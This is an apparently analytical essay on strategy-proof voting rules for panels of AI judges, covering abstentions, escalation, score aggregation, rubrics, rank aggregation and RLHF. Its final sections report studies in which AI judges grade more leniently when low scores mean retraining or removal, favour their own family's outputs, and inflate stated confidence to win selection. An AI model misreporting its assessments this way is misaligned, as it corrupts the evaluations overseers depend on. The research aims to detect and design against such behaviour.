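| five accept votes | reject, reject, reject, reject, reject, accept |

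For five judges who can abstain, six decisions with two options each give 64 anonymous, strategy-proof rules, including the two that ignore the votes. If the judges cannot abstain, there are only seven. In general, Basile and colleagues count 2ⁿ⁺¹ such rules for n judges when they can abstain and n + 2 when they cannot.

Abstentions also let judges manipulate the verdict as a group. A judge that would honestly abstain because it does not care about the verdict can instead vote accept to help one that wants the item accepted, and lose nothing by doing so. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (Basile, Bhaskara Rao and Rao, 2025) considers a stricter condition, under which no group can lie so that some members gain and none lose. Among rules that can return both verdicts on panels of three or more, only vetoes meet it. Under the rule in the third row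 of the table, for example, a single reject vote blocks the item even if indifferent judges vote accept.

### Ties and neutrality

Abstentions cause a more basic problem for neutral rules. A neutral rule must reverse its verdict when every vote is reversed, but if every judge abstains, reversing the votes changes nothing. A rule that always returns accept or reject therefore can't be neutral. A designer can either fix a default verdict and give up neutrality, or allow ties. A tie may send the item to a person, which makes escalation a third verdict.

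Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou allow ties and assume that a judge that prefers one verdict ranks a tie below that verdict and above the other. Under their rules, if all members of a listed coalition vote for the same verdict, the panel adopts it. Otherwise, the panel applies a default rule that is neutral and strategy-proof, such as simple majority. UK AISI's software fits this pattern. It needs three votes out of five for either grade and otherwise gives none, so its default rule always produces a tie.

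The sequential version needs an extra condition. Suppose the panel consults judges 1 and 2 first, then judge 3. This is majority rule when everyone votes. Now suppose judge 1 votes accept, judge 2 is unsure and judge 3 votes reject. If judge 3 decided, the panel would reject on a vote of one to one. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou therefore let a later group decide only if each earlier group contains at least one vote for the same verdict. Neither judge 1 nor judge 2 votes reject, so the panel uses the default rule.

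Their construction does not produce every neutral, strategy-proof rule. When all the judges vote, some listed coalition always agrees, so the panel never ties. The construction therefore leaves out simple majority on an even panel, which ties when the votes split equally. In 2024, Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou knew of no characterization of the neutral, strategy-proof rules when judges can be indifferent, and none seems to have appeared since. The 2025 paper by Basile, Bhaskara Rao and Rao gives a common structure for several classes of strategy-proof rules, but neutral rules are not among them.

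The closest older result is in *The Theory of Representative Majority Decision* (Fishburn, 1971), which gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a rule to be a hierarchy of majority votes. But hierarchies are only some of the neutral, strategy-proof rules. UK AISI's rule is neutral and strategy-proof, but it gives no grade when one judge votes accept and all the others abstain. A hierarchy that includes that judge would accept, because nothing opposes the vote at any level.

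If ties are allowed, however, a plain description of the whole class follows from the definitions. The designer chooses a set of profiles on which the panel accepts. The panel rejects on the reversals of those profiles and ties on all the others. The set must meet two conditions:

- If a profile is in the set, it stays there when a judge moves from reject to unsure or from unsure to accept.
- The set never contains both a profile and its reversal.

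Every neutral, strategy-proof rule has such a set, because neutrality fixes the rejecting profiles and monotonicity gives the first condition. Conversely, any set that meets both conditions gives a neutral rule with one outcome for each profile. Moving a judge towards accept can only leave that outcome unchanged or move it towards accept, with a tie ranked between reject and accept.

There are nine rules of this kind for two judges, compared with two when the judges must vote and the panel cannot tie. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou's construction gives four of the nine. In these, one judge's vote always prevails, and the other judge either decides when the first abstains or never decides. The remaining five include simple majority and the rule that ties unless both judges vote the same way. The description is less informative than Moulin's property because it gives no compact list of coalitions,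 and a panel of five has 243 profiles to sort.

### Unsure and unreadable answers

An AI judge that answers "unsure" usually lacks evidence, which is different from having no preference. It may strongly prefer the correct verdict without being able to tell which one that is. The theory does not cover how such a judge should vote. But under a monotone rule, a judge that prefers one verdict cannot gain by claiming to be unsure or by returning an answer that the software cannot read.

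Many ways of handling a missing vote meet this standard, but their error rates can differ greatly. The table compares two of them for the same five judges, assuming that missing answers are unrelated to the item's quality. Each cell gives the share of bad items accepted, then the share of good items rejected.

| Judges that vote | At least three accept votes | More accept votes than reject votes |
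|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8%, 0.86% | 5.8%, 0.86% |
| 4 | 2.7%, 5.2% | 2.7%, 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.8%, 27.1% | 10.4%, 2.8% |
| 2 | 0%, 100% | 4%, 19% |

With one vote missing, the two rules agree, because both reject an item when the other four judges split evenly. With two missing, the fixed quota becomes much stricter, while the rule that compares accept and reject votes becomes more lenient. The fixed quota is safer when a wrong accept is the worse error, and it is also harder to exploit. Text hidden in an item might garble a judge's answer even if it cannot make the judge vote accept. Losing votes this way never helps a bad item under the fixed quota, but if votes are only compared with each other, losing two of the five raises the item's chance of passing from 5.8% to 10.4%.

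When the fixed quota gives every judge a veto, one unreadable answer is enough to reject an item. If each of five judges independently returns an unreadable answer on 1% of items, a panel that needs five accept votes rejects 4.9% of items for that reason alone. The designer can let the panel ignore unreadable answers and block an item only on an explicit reject, but then a single accept vote can be enough to accept an item when the other four answers are unreadable.

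Calling in a spare judge avoids this choice and does not weaken the guarantee. Suppose judge 3 returns an unreadable answer and a spare judge votes in its place. The verdict is then the same as if judge 3 had cast that vote itself. Under a strategy-proof rule, no vote gets judge 3 a better verdict than its honest vote would, so it gains nothing by failing on purpose.

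## Third options, scores and rubrics

Moulin's 1983 theorem on neutral, strategy-proof rules applies only to panels that choose between two verdicts. Many panels have more to decide because they can pass a difficult item to a person, give a score, or judge an item on several criteria. Each of these additions can give judges a reason to report falsely, even if a majority vote between accept and reject would not.

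### Why a third verdict causes trouble

Suppose each judge on a panel of five can vote to accept an item, reject it or escalate it to a person. The verdict with the most votes wins, and ties count as reject. Two judges vote accept and two vote reject. The fifth ranks escalate first, accept second and reject last. If it votes honestly for escalate, accept and reject tie and the panel rejects. If it votes accept instead, accept wins by three votes to two, so the false vote gets this judge its second choice instead of its last.

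This rule is monotone, which would make it strategy-proof if there were only two verdicts, because a judge could then gain only by getting its favourite. With three verdicts, a judge can also gain by changing the outcome from its last choice to its second, and monotonicity does not prevent this.

If a deterministic rule can return at least three verdicts and judges may rank them in any order, the rule is strategy-proof only if one judge is a dictator, meaning that the rule always returns that judge's favourite. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved this independently.

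The proof is short for two judges and three verdicts. Each judge reports a full ranking. Call the verdicts that judge 2 can still obtain, once judge 1 has reported, the menu. Economists call this an option set, and Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, attributes its wide use to a 1990 article by Barberà and Peleg. Let x be judge 1's favourite, and y and z the other two verdicts. If the rule is strategy-proof, five things follow:

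1. Judge 2 always gets the verdict it likes best on the menu, since otherwise it would gain by misreporting.
2. The menu always contains x. The rule returns x for some pair of reports, so judge 1 can obtain x against that report from judge 2, and its honest report must do so too. It follows that a verdict wins whenever both judges like it best.
3. The menu depends only on judge 1's favourite. Suppose two rankings both put x first, but only one of them leaves z on the menu. If judge 2 ranks z first and x second, that ranking leads to z and the other leads to x. Judge 1 would gain by reporting the other.
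4. The menu cannot be just x and y. If it were, a judge 2 with the ranking z, y, x would get y. A judge 1 with the ranking x, z, y would then get its last choice, but by naming z as its favourite it could get z. So the menu is either x alone or all three verdicts.
5. The menu is of the same kind whatever judge 1's favourite is. Suppose naming x left only x, while naming y left all three verdicts. If judge 2 liked z best, a judge 1 with the ranking y, x, z would get z by being honest and x by lying.

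If the menu always contains only judge 1's favourite, judge 1 is a dictator. If it always contains everything, judge 2 is.

### Escalation and the median vote

The theorem assumes that judges may rank the verdicts in any order. Escalation lies between the other two verdicts, so a designer may be able to rule out some rankings. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) studies voters with single-peaked preferences, which means that on either side of a voter's favourite, options get worse for that voter the further away they are. With the verdicts in the order reject, escalate, accept, a judge whose favourite is accept or reject must rank escalate second. A judge whose favourite is escalate may rank the other two either way.

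With these preferences, the median vote is strategy-proof. The panel puts the votes in order and returns the middle one, so reject, reject, escalate, accept, accept gives escalate. A judge that wants accept already votes for the top option, so changing its vote could only lower the median or leave it unchanged. If a judge wants escalate and the median is accept, switching its vote to reject or accept would still leave the median at accept. Weymark credits Duncan Black with showing in 1948 that this rule is strategy-proof for an odd number of voters.

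Moulin also identified the other strategy-proof rules in which each judge reports only its favourite. An anonymous rule of this kind takes the median of the n judges' votes and n + 1 fixed votes, which the designer chooses in advance. With five judges there are six fixed votes, and the panel returns the sixth of the 11 votes once they are sorted. If two of the fixed votes are for accept, the panel accepts when at least four judges vote to accept. The fixed votes set one quota for accepting and another for rejecting, and the panel escalates every item that meets neither.

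| Votes needed to accept | Votes needed to reject | Fixed votes for reject, escalate, accept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3, 0, 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1, 4, 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4, 0, 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 5, 0, 1 |

The first row is the simple median, and the third sends every item to a person unless the judges are unanimous. The two quotas must total at least six so that five judges can never meet both. There are 28 such rules for five judges, including three that ignore the votes.

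Escalation also helps panels with an even number of judges. A panel of four can require three votes to accept, three to reject, and escalate everything else. This rule treats all the judges alike and favors neither accept nor reject, which is impossible for a panel of four that must always choose one or the other.

If the rule does not have to be anonymous, the designer chooses which coalitions can force a reject and which can prevent an accept. Any coalition that can force a reject must also be able to prevent an accept. A judge with single-peaked preferences then has no reason to vote dishonestly.

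If a panel treats votes to escalate as abstentions, a judge can sometimes get the result it wants by voting falsely. Suppose the votes are accept, accept, reject, escalate, escalate, and the panel compares only accepts with rejects, escalating ties. It accepts the item by two to one. A judge that wants escalation can vote reject instead, which creates a tie and gets the item escalated. If the panel instead takes the median vote, with escalate placed between reject and accept, it escalates the item without any judge voting falsely.

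The guarantee fails if a judge ranks escalation last. Suppose the panel is judging a reply in a live chat, and one judge ranks accept first, reject second and escalate last because escalating would keep the customer waiting for a person. Of the other two judges, one votes reject and one votes escalate. If the first judge votes accept, the median is escalate, its last choice. It gets a better result by voting reject, because the panel then rejects the reply.

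Putting the verdicts in a different order sometimes solves this. Three verdicts have a suitable order exactly when there is one that no judge ever ranks last, because that verdict can go in the middle. If some judges might rank escalation last, others acceptance and others rejection, no order works.

### Average and median scores

Judges who give scores can report many values, but a pass mark still reduces the panel's decision to accept or reject. Whether the voting rule is strategy-proof depends on how the panel combines the scores.

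Suppose three judges give an item 7, 5 and 5 out of 10, and the pass mark is 6. Each judge prefers acceptance if its own score is at least 6. The average is 5.67, so the panel rejects the item. If the first judge reports 9 instead of 7, the average rises to 6.33 and the panel accepts it. The median is 5 in both cases, so a panel using the median would reject the item either way.

A judge could also make an item fail by reporting a low score. In the sample run from Microsoft's manual, the scores were 0.80, 0.60 and 0.80, and the pass mark was 0.7. If the second judge reported 0.40 instead, the average would fall from 0.73 to 0.67 and the item would fail. The median would stay at 0.80, so the item would still pass under a median rule.

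For an odd panel, requiring the median score to reach a pass mark is equivalent to simple majority, because the median reaches the mark exactly when a majority of the scores do. Requiring the lowest score to reach the mark means requiring unanimity, and requiring the second-lowest of five scores to reach it means a quota of four. All these rules are strategy-proof because the verdict depends only on which scores reach the mark.

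On an even panel, the usual median is the average of the two middle scores, so a judge can again change the result by exaggerating. With scores of 4, 5, 6.5 and 9, the median is 5.75 and the item fails. If the third judge reports 8 instead of 6.5, the median becomes 6.5 and the item passes. A designer can avoid this by using the lower of the two middle scores, which means requiring three of the four judges to pass the item.

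Averaging uses information that the median discards. If the scores are 1, 6 and 6, the median passes the item and the average fails it. The average gives the better answer if the first judge has found a serious fault that the others missed. But this advantage depends on honest scores. Under averaging, a judge whose only aim is to get its preferred verdict does best by reporting 10 to accept and 0 to reject. If all five judges on a panel do this, averaging becomes a quota rule, with a quota of three at a pass mark of 6 and four at a pass mark of 7. The log of scores then no longer shows how good the judges think each item is.

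Some panels report the score itself, without a pass mark. If each judge wants that score to be as close as possible to its own, its preferences are single-peaked and the median is again strategy-proof. The average is not, since the first judge in the example can overstate its score to raise the average from 5.67 to 6.33, closer to its true score of 7. Moulin's fixed votes become fixed scores here. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) shows that more rules are strategy-proof when judges care only about the distance from their own score, so that a judge whose score is 7 ranks 6 and 8 equally.

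### Rubrics with several criteria

A rubric can cause trouble even if every question on it has a yes-or-no answer. Suppose that a panel should accept an answer only if it is both correct and safe, and that three judges assess it as follows:

| | Correct? | Safe? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

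The panel accepts the answer if it votes on each criterion and then applies the rubric, but rejects it if it votes only on the verdict. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, discuss the same pattern, known as the discursive paradox, in a committee that grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. They call the two methods premise-based and conclusion-based voting.

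Voting by criterion can give a judge a reason to lie. Judge 2 wants to reject the answer because it is unsafe, but the other two judges outvote it on safety. If Judge 2 falsely says that the answer is incorrect, the answer fails on correctness by two votes to one and the panel rejects it. Judge 3 could get the same result by falsely saying that the answer is unsafe. A majority vote on the verdict alone gives neither judge a reason to lie, but the panel then has no collective view on why the answer failed.

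Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a judge that disagrees with the panel on a statement could change the panel's view on it to match its own by submitting different judgments. They prove that a rule is not manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic. Independence means that the panel's view on each statement depends only on the judges' views on that statement. Voting by criterion is not independent. If judges 2 and 3 both thought the answer was neither correct nor safe, the three judges would have the same views on the verdict as in the table, but the panel would reject the answer.

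A judge who has an opportunity to manipulate the result may have no motive to do so, so Dietrich and List also consider what the judges want. If judges want the panel's views to be as close as possible to their own on every statement, non-manipulability and strategy-proofness are equivalent. But a judge might believe one thing and want the panel to conclude another. In their example, an oil company's owner believes that carbon emissions cause warming but does not want an official committee to say so, because taxes would rise.

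Their main theorem is an analogue of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers sets of statements with sufficiently rich logical connections, including a set of criteria, a verdict and the rule that links them. If judges may hold any consistent views, the panel must always reach a complete and consistent set of views, and every statement could be either accepted or rejected, then only a dictatorship is non-manipulable.

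In this theorem, the judges may also disagree about the rule that links the criteria to the verdict. The designer of a rubric usually fixes that rule, and fixing it allows one more kind of panel, which answers yes to a question only if every judge in a fixed group does. If all the judges in the example belong to that group, the answer fails on correctness, on safety and on the verdict, so the paradox disappears.

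No other non-manipulable rule gives a full set of answers to this rubric. If all the judges call an answer safe, the verdict depends only on correctness, so the coalitions that can secure a yes on correctness must be the same ones that can secure a yes on the verdict. By the same argument, they must also be the ones that can secure a yes on safety. Suppose that only the members of one such coalition say "correct" and only the members of another say "safe". Both criteria pass, so the panel must accept. But only the judges in both coalitions vote to accept, so their overlap must also be able to secure a yes. Since this holds for any two such coalitions, the judges common to all of them can secure a yes together, and each of them has a veto. If there is only one such judge, the rule is a dictatorship.

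Dietrich and List describe other ways out. One is to let the panel leave some questions open. With five judges and two criteria, the panel can require four votes for either a yes or a no. If four judges call an answer correct and four call it safe, at least three think it is both, so there cannot be four votes to reject it. The panel's answers never contradict one another, but a three-two split leaves a question unanswered. Another way is to rely on judges who differ only in strictness, so that a lenient judge says yes whenever a stricter one does. Majority votes on all the questions are then consistent.

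Voting by criterion is also strategy-proof if the judges care only about the panel's views on the criteria and not about the verdict. If they care only about the verdict, each can safely answer every criterion to suit the verdict it prefers. Judges 2 and 3 would then say no to both criteria, and the panel would reject, as it would if it voted on the verdict alone. Dietrich and List prove that the two methods always give the same verdict when such judges answer this way.

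Voting by criterion still has some merit when judges are honest. Suppose each of three judges is right on each criterion 80% of the time, independently. Voting by criterion accepts 80.3% of answers that are correct and safe, compared with 70.5% for voting on the verdict. But it also accepts 9.3% of answers that are correct but unsafe, compared with 6.9%. A designer who mainly fears unsafe answers therefore has a second reason to prefer voting on the verdict. The judges can still record their reasons, as long as the panel does not use them to compute the verdict.

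### Ranking several answers

A panel may have to rank several answers. Ranking two answers is the same as choosing between two verdicts, but with more answers it becomes hard to define which rankings a judge prefers. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that a judge prefers rankings with a smaller Kemeny distance to its own. The Kemeny distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of answers that they put in opposite orders.

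The well-known Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the judges' rankings. Lederer shows how a judge can manipulate it. Five judges rank four answers as abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb, and the rule returns dabc. That result orders four pairs of answers differently from the fourth judge's ranking. If the fourth judge reports cbda instead of bcda, the rule returns cdab, which differs from the judge's true ranking on only three pairs.

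Lederer's main theorem is that no anonymous and unanimous rule is strategy-proof if there are at least five answers and an even number of judges, or four answers and a number of judges divisible by four. A rule is unanimous if it ranks one answer above another whenever all judges agree that it should. The proof starts from two small cases. In one, with two judges and five answers, a computer turned the three requirements into a logical formula with about 59 million clauses and showed that nothing satisfies it. Lederer then extended the result to larger panels and longer lists, and the proof checker Isabelle verified the whole argument.

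The theorem still allows some rules for small panels. With three answers, the Kemeny rule is strategy-proof if it breaks ties suitably. With four answers and three or five judges, a computer search found rules that meet all three requirements. But with four answers and three or more judges, no strategy-proof rule returns the majority's ranking every time the majority's pairwise choices form one.

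Lederer also measured how much a judge can gain by lying, comparing how many pairs of answers the panel orders the judge's way with and without the lie. With ten answers, a lie under the Kemeny rule can multiply this number by at least 35 in the worst case. The factor is at most eight under the Minimal Compromise rule, which orders answers by the worst position any judge gives them. A factor of eight is still large, so a designer who needs only an accept or reject for each answer has good reason not to ask judges for a ranking.

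### Training on several judges' feedback

Judges' reports can also shape a model's training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and an algorithm uses their comparisons to train a model to produce outputs they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who misreport their preferences to steer the trained model. It assumes that each labeler's value for an output is a weighted sum of the output's features.

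In one example, labeler 1 cares only about the first of two features and labeler 2 only about the second. Output a has the features (1/2, 1/2) and output b has (3/4, 0). If both labelers are honest, a has the higher total value, so labeler 1 gets 1/2. But if labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as it likes the first, b has the higher reported total, so labeler 1 gets 3/4. In a more extreme example, one labeler exaggerates a feature that nobody cares about and makes the trained model almost worthless to the whole group.

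A strategy-proof method prevents this, but it can lower the average value of the output to the labelers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategy-proof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value. The proof turns elections into training problems and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If one of ten labelers is a dictator, the model produces that labeler's favourite output even if the other nine consider it worthless. An output that the dictator likes almost as much and the other nine like best would be worth nearly ten times as much to the group. More data doesn't reduce the loss, because the loss comes from the incentives.

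Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids the worst case by making a further assumption. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from its comparisons, with a margin of error. (An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes the observed comparisons most probable.)
2. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers, allowing for every combination of weights within the margins of error.
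3. Choose the model whose value is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The extra assumption is that training can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. If the weights are known exactly, the best model then maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. For an odd number of labelers, this is a separate majority vote on each feature, so no labeler gains by lying.

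In practice the method has to estimate the weights, and estimation errors can change the sign of a median, so it is only approximately strategy-proof. Apart from logarithmic terms, the most a labeler can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The limit is higher if a labeler's comparisons cover the possible models poorly. The trained model approaches the best one as labelers and comparisons increase, but one term in the bound on its shortfall grows as k√(d/n), where k is the number of labelers. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term constant.

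Much of this carries over to panels of reward models, including the worst-case factor of k, which does not depend on the labelers being human. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that each submit a reward model to a shared training run. The provider maximises the sum of the rewards, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A group that gives all responses positive but unequal rewards can always gain by understating the reward for the response it likes least. Payments can remove this incentive. A finished reward model only computes scores, so the incentive to misreport lies with whoever trains or supplies it.

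The median method is harder to transfer because most reward models are neural networks whose scores are not weighted sums of a few known features. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave such rewards to future work. Reward models do output their scores directly, though, so the method would not have to estimate them from comparisons.

Nor is it enough to take the median score of each response and pick the response with the highest median. Suppose three reward models score two responses:

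| | Response x | Response y |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Model 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Median | 6 | 7 |

Response y wins, although models 1 and 3 both score x higher. If model 1's supplier lowers its score for y from 7 to 1, the median for y falls to 2 and x wins. The median was safe earlier because the panel compared it with a fixed pass mark, but here the panel compares it with the other response's median. For two responses, a designer can instead use simple majority, counting how many models prefer each one, and x then wins without any false score. With three or more responses, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again unless the designer can restrict the models' possible preferences.

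## Whether AI judges misreport, and whether they stop when it cannot pay

A strategy-proof rule removes one motive for a false vote. How much this helps a panel depends on whether AI judges act on such motives and whether they vote honestly once a false vote cannot benefit them. Several experiments from 2026 bear on these questions, but none tested a panel voting to accept or reject under one of Moulin's rules.

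### Wanting a verdict and assessing an item

A judge's preference is the verdict it would choose alone, so a researcher can elicit it by telling the judge that its vote is the only one. The judge's assessment of the item can differ from its preference, and the best evidence of that assessment is what the judge reports when nothing depends on the answer. For example, a model may assess a query from its own family as wrong and still prefer to accept it. Its vote to accept then misstates its assessment but truthfully reports its preference, and strategy-proofness concerns only the preference.

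An experiment can separate these cases by holding the item fixed and changing one other thing:

| What the researcher changes | What it shows if the vote changes too |
|---|---|
| What the verdict will lead to | The vote depends on more than the quality of the item |
| Who the judge thinks produced the item | The judge favours or disfavours some producers |
| The voting rule, or the votes the judge expects from others | The judge may be misreporting its preference to get a better verdict |

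Only a change in the rule or the expected votes tests for manipulation in the sense of Moulin's theorem.

A judge also needs a stable preference before it can misreport one. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked models from four families to choose the better of two answers, then asked again with the order reversed. The two choices conflicted in 55.4% of cases, mostly because the models favoured whichever answer came first. A judge like that has no fixed preference, so the theory does not apply to it. An accept-or-reject panel avoids this problem because each judge sees one item at a time.

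### Judges that know what a low score leads to

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges grade differently when they know the consequences. They collected 1,520 answers, ranging from safe to openly harmful, and had three AI judges label each one safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One set was neutral. The other three each added a consequence for the model under evaluation: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent removal, or high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

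Gupta and colleagues emphasise a result from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It judged subtly harmful answers to requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. It labelled 33.1% of the answers unsafe under neutral instructions, but only 23.3% when high scores led to deployment. The share of unsafe verdicts on these answers fell for all nine combinations of judge and consequence, by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points.

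The pattern was weaker elsewhere. Knowing the consequences often made the judges more lenient, but not always. Across HarmBench and a second safety benchmark, WildGuard, the share of unsafe verdicts fell in 46 of 72 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. On a third benchmark, made up of ordinary questions, the judges became more likely to call a refusal to answer unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues expected judges to be stricter when high scores led to deployment, because releasing an unsafe model could harm many people. They suggest that training has made the judges generally inclined to avoid conflict when the stakes are high, and that the judges are not reasoning about the consequences.

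Another possible explanation is that the judges favour the model they are grading. By a simple calculation, they would then be lenient in all three cases, to spare that model retraining or removal and to help it reach deployment. But the threat of removal should then have had the largest effect, and it often did not. For DeepSeek-R1 on the subtly harmful answers, it lowered the share of unsafe verdicts by 2.3 points, compared with 7.1 for retraining. Neither explanation easily accounts for the WildGuard results, where two of the three judges became slightly stricter on average when high scores led to deployment.

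DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a keyword search of 4,560 of these reasoning texts found no mention of the consequences. Gupta and colleagues conclude that reading a judge's reasoning will not reveal this bias. The count of zero is a little surprising, because the keywords included "consequence" and "production", which a model might well use when discussing a harmful answer. The search may therefore have missed some texts.

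Each judge in the experiment decided alone, with no other votes to anticipate, so the experiment does not show judges exploiting a voting rule. If the added instructions made a judge prefer a verdict of "safe", it voted for that verdict, as it would on a panel with majority rule. The simple remedy is to leave the consequences out of the judge's instructions.

### Judges that favour their own family

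A judge may also prefer a verdict because of who produced the item. Many studies have found that language models rate their own outputs highly, but a good model's outputs may deserve high ratings. Studies from 2026 that try to separate bias from quality reach different results.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated their own and one another's sets on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had chosen them. Seven of the ten rated their own sets higher on average, but the models with the largest gaps also tended to choose sets that other judges liked. After adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and dropping two judges that gave nearly everything the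 same scores, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points, effectively zero.

The bias returned in a second experiment, in which the judges rated sets labelled either as their own or as another language model's. Half of the labels were false. Sets labelled "own" scored about 0.4 points higher on average, regardless of which model had actually chosen them. Compared with the blind ratings, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them.

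Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* that AI judges favour their own answers even when the answers are unlabelled. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight favoured their own answers, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. Because the comparison is between rankings of the same answer, a model does not seem more biased just because it writes better answers. One judge might be right about its own answers and the other seven wrong, but that is unlikely to explain the same pattern in all eight.

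Showing the models' names weakened the effect slightly, by 0.09 places. A judge in the medical study had to recognise its own name, whereas in the labels experiment Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that a set was its own. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

The difference between the blind results may come from what the judges read. The story elements were ready-made sentences, the same for every model, while the medical answers were in each model's own words. Awuni and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. Their judges graded outputs from other models in the same family, but never their own. Each of the four families got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families. Adjusting for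 this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that does not prove that familiarity causes the effect.

Awuni and colleagues also show that this bias is easy to mismeasure. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gave the Qwen judge a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge none. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so every judge tended to favour Qwen. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family, the Qwen and Yi judges both had a bias of 7.6 points.

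No strategy-proof rule removes a judge's bias toward its own family's answers, because a judge that wants those answers accepted is voting honestly when it accepts them. No other rule that uses only the votes can remove the bias either. If judge 1 accepts one answer because of who wrote it and another because it is good, and the other judges' votes are the same for both answers, the rule must return the same verdict for both.

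A designer has to deal with the bias in other ways, such as excluding judges from the same family as the model under review, hiding who wrote each item, or mixing families on the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of families altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that weighted every family equally.

### Inflated confidence and payments for honest reports

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of misreporting for gain. Six language-model agents each find a piece of information for a web query and report how likely it is to be relevant, from 0 to 1. The system uses the two contributions with the highest reported confidence.

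Zhou and colleagues recorded each agent's confidence, then asked for it again under different rewards while keeping the agent's contribution and evidence fixed. When selection brought a reward, agents reported confidence 0.218 higher on average than when they were asked again with no reward, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Because the evidence was the same, the reward is the likely cause. The researchers had described the payoff to the agents, so the experiment does not show that models pursue such goals without being given them.

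A common way to encourage honest probabilities is to pay for accuracy. Let q be the agent's belief that its contribution is relevant and r its report, and let y be 1 if the contribution proves relevant and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, in the form used here, pays

1 − (r − y)²

On average, an agent that reports r instead of q loses (r − q)², so honesty earns the most if the score is the only payment. Selection changes this. If selection is worth b, and the score has a weight of η, an agent that must overstate its confidence by d to be selected gains b and loses ηd². Overstating pays whenever

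b > ηd²

Suppose η is 1, selection is worth 0.1, and an agent with a belief of 0.6 must report 0.7 to be selected. By overstating its belief, the agent loses 0.01 in accuracy score but gains 0.1 from selection. A heavier weight on accuracy makes overstatement less common but cannot prevent it, because an agent just below the cutoff needs to overstate only slightly. In the experiment, adding the accuracy score reduced the average rise in confidence to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

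Zhou and colleagues tested two payment schemes that address this. In compensated scoring, which they credit to Craig Boutilier, the system still pays the agent for accuracy but deducts exactly what selection is worth to it. Selection then brings the agent no net benefit, so its only incentive is the accuracy score.

Their own scheme, audited pivot scoring, also charges each agent for displacing others. If there is only one place and it is worth 1, the selected agent receives 1 if its contribution proves relevant and pays the highest confidence reported by any rejected agent. Suppose an agent believes its contribution has a 0.6 chance of being relevant but overstates this to displace an agent reporting 0.7. It receives 0.6 on average and pays 0.7, so it loses 0.1, in addition to what it loses in accuracy by overstating. The system can check a random sample of contributions instead of all of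 them and scale up the payments that depend on the results. This keeps the average payment the same but makes individual payments much more variable.

In a separate test, the agents had a tool that showed the expected payoff of every possible report without saying which was best. With the accuracy score alone, 75.3% crossed the cutoff, compared with 2.1% under compensated scoring and 0.8% under audited pivot scoring. These models mostly stopped overstating when they could see that it would not raise their payoff. Under the accuracy score alone, more agents crossed the cutoff with the tool than without it, though the two tests are not strictly comparable. Calculating payoffs more accurately may make an agent better at exploiting a flawed rule.

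The payments depend on strong assumptions:

- The system knows exactly what selection is worth to each agent, and the agent has no outside interest in being selected.
- Each agent maximises its average payoff in the current round, without regard to risk or to later rounds.
- The agents do not collude, and their contributions are fixed before they report.
- The system can eventually find out whether a contribution was relevant, and it chooses which ones to check without looking at the reports.

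Small errors in the first assumption can make both methods much less accurate. When the estimated value of selection was off by 5%, audited pivot scoring selected exactly the right agents on only 46.5% of queries, and compensated scoring did so on about 15%.

An accept-or-reject panel faces the same problem if it weights votes by the judges' stated confidence, because a judge can then gain influence by claiming to be certain. Simple majority avoids this without payments, since it gives every vote the same weight.

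### When honesty is obviously safe

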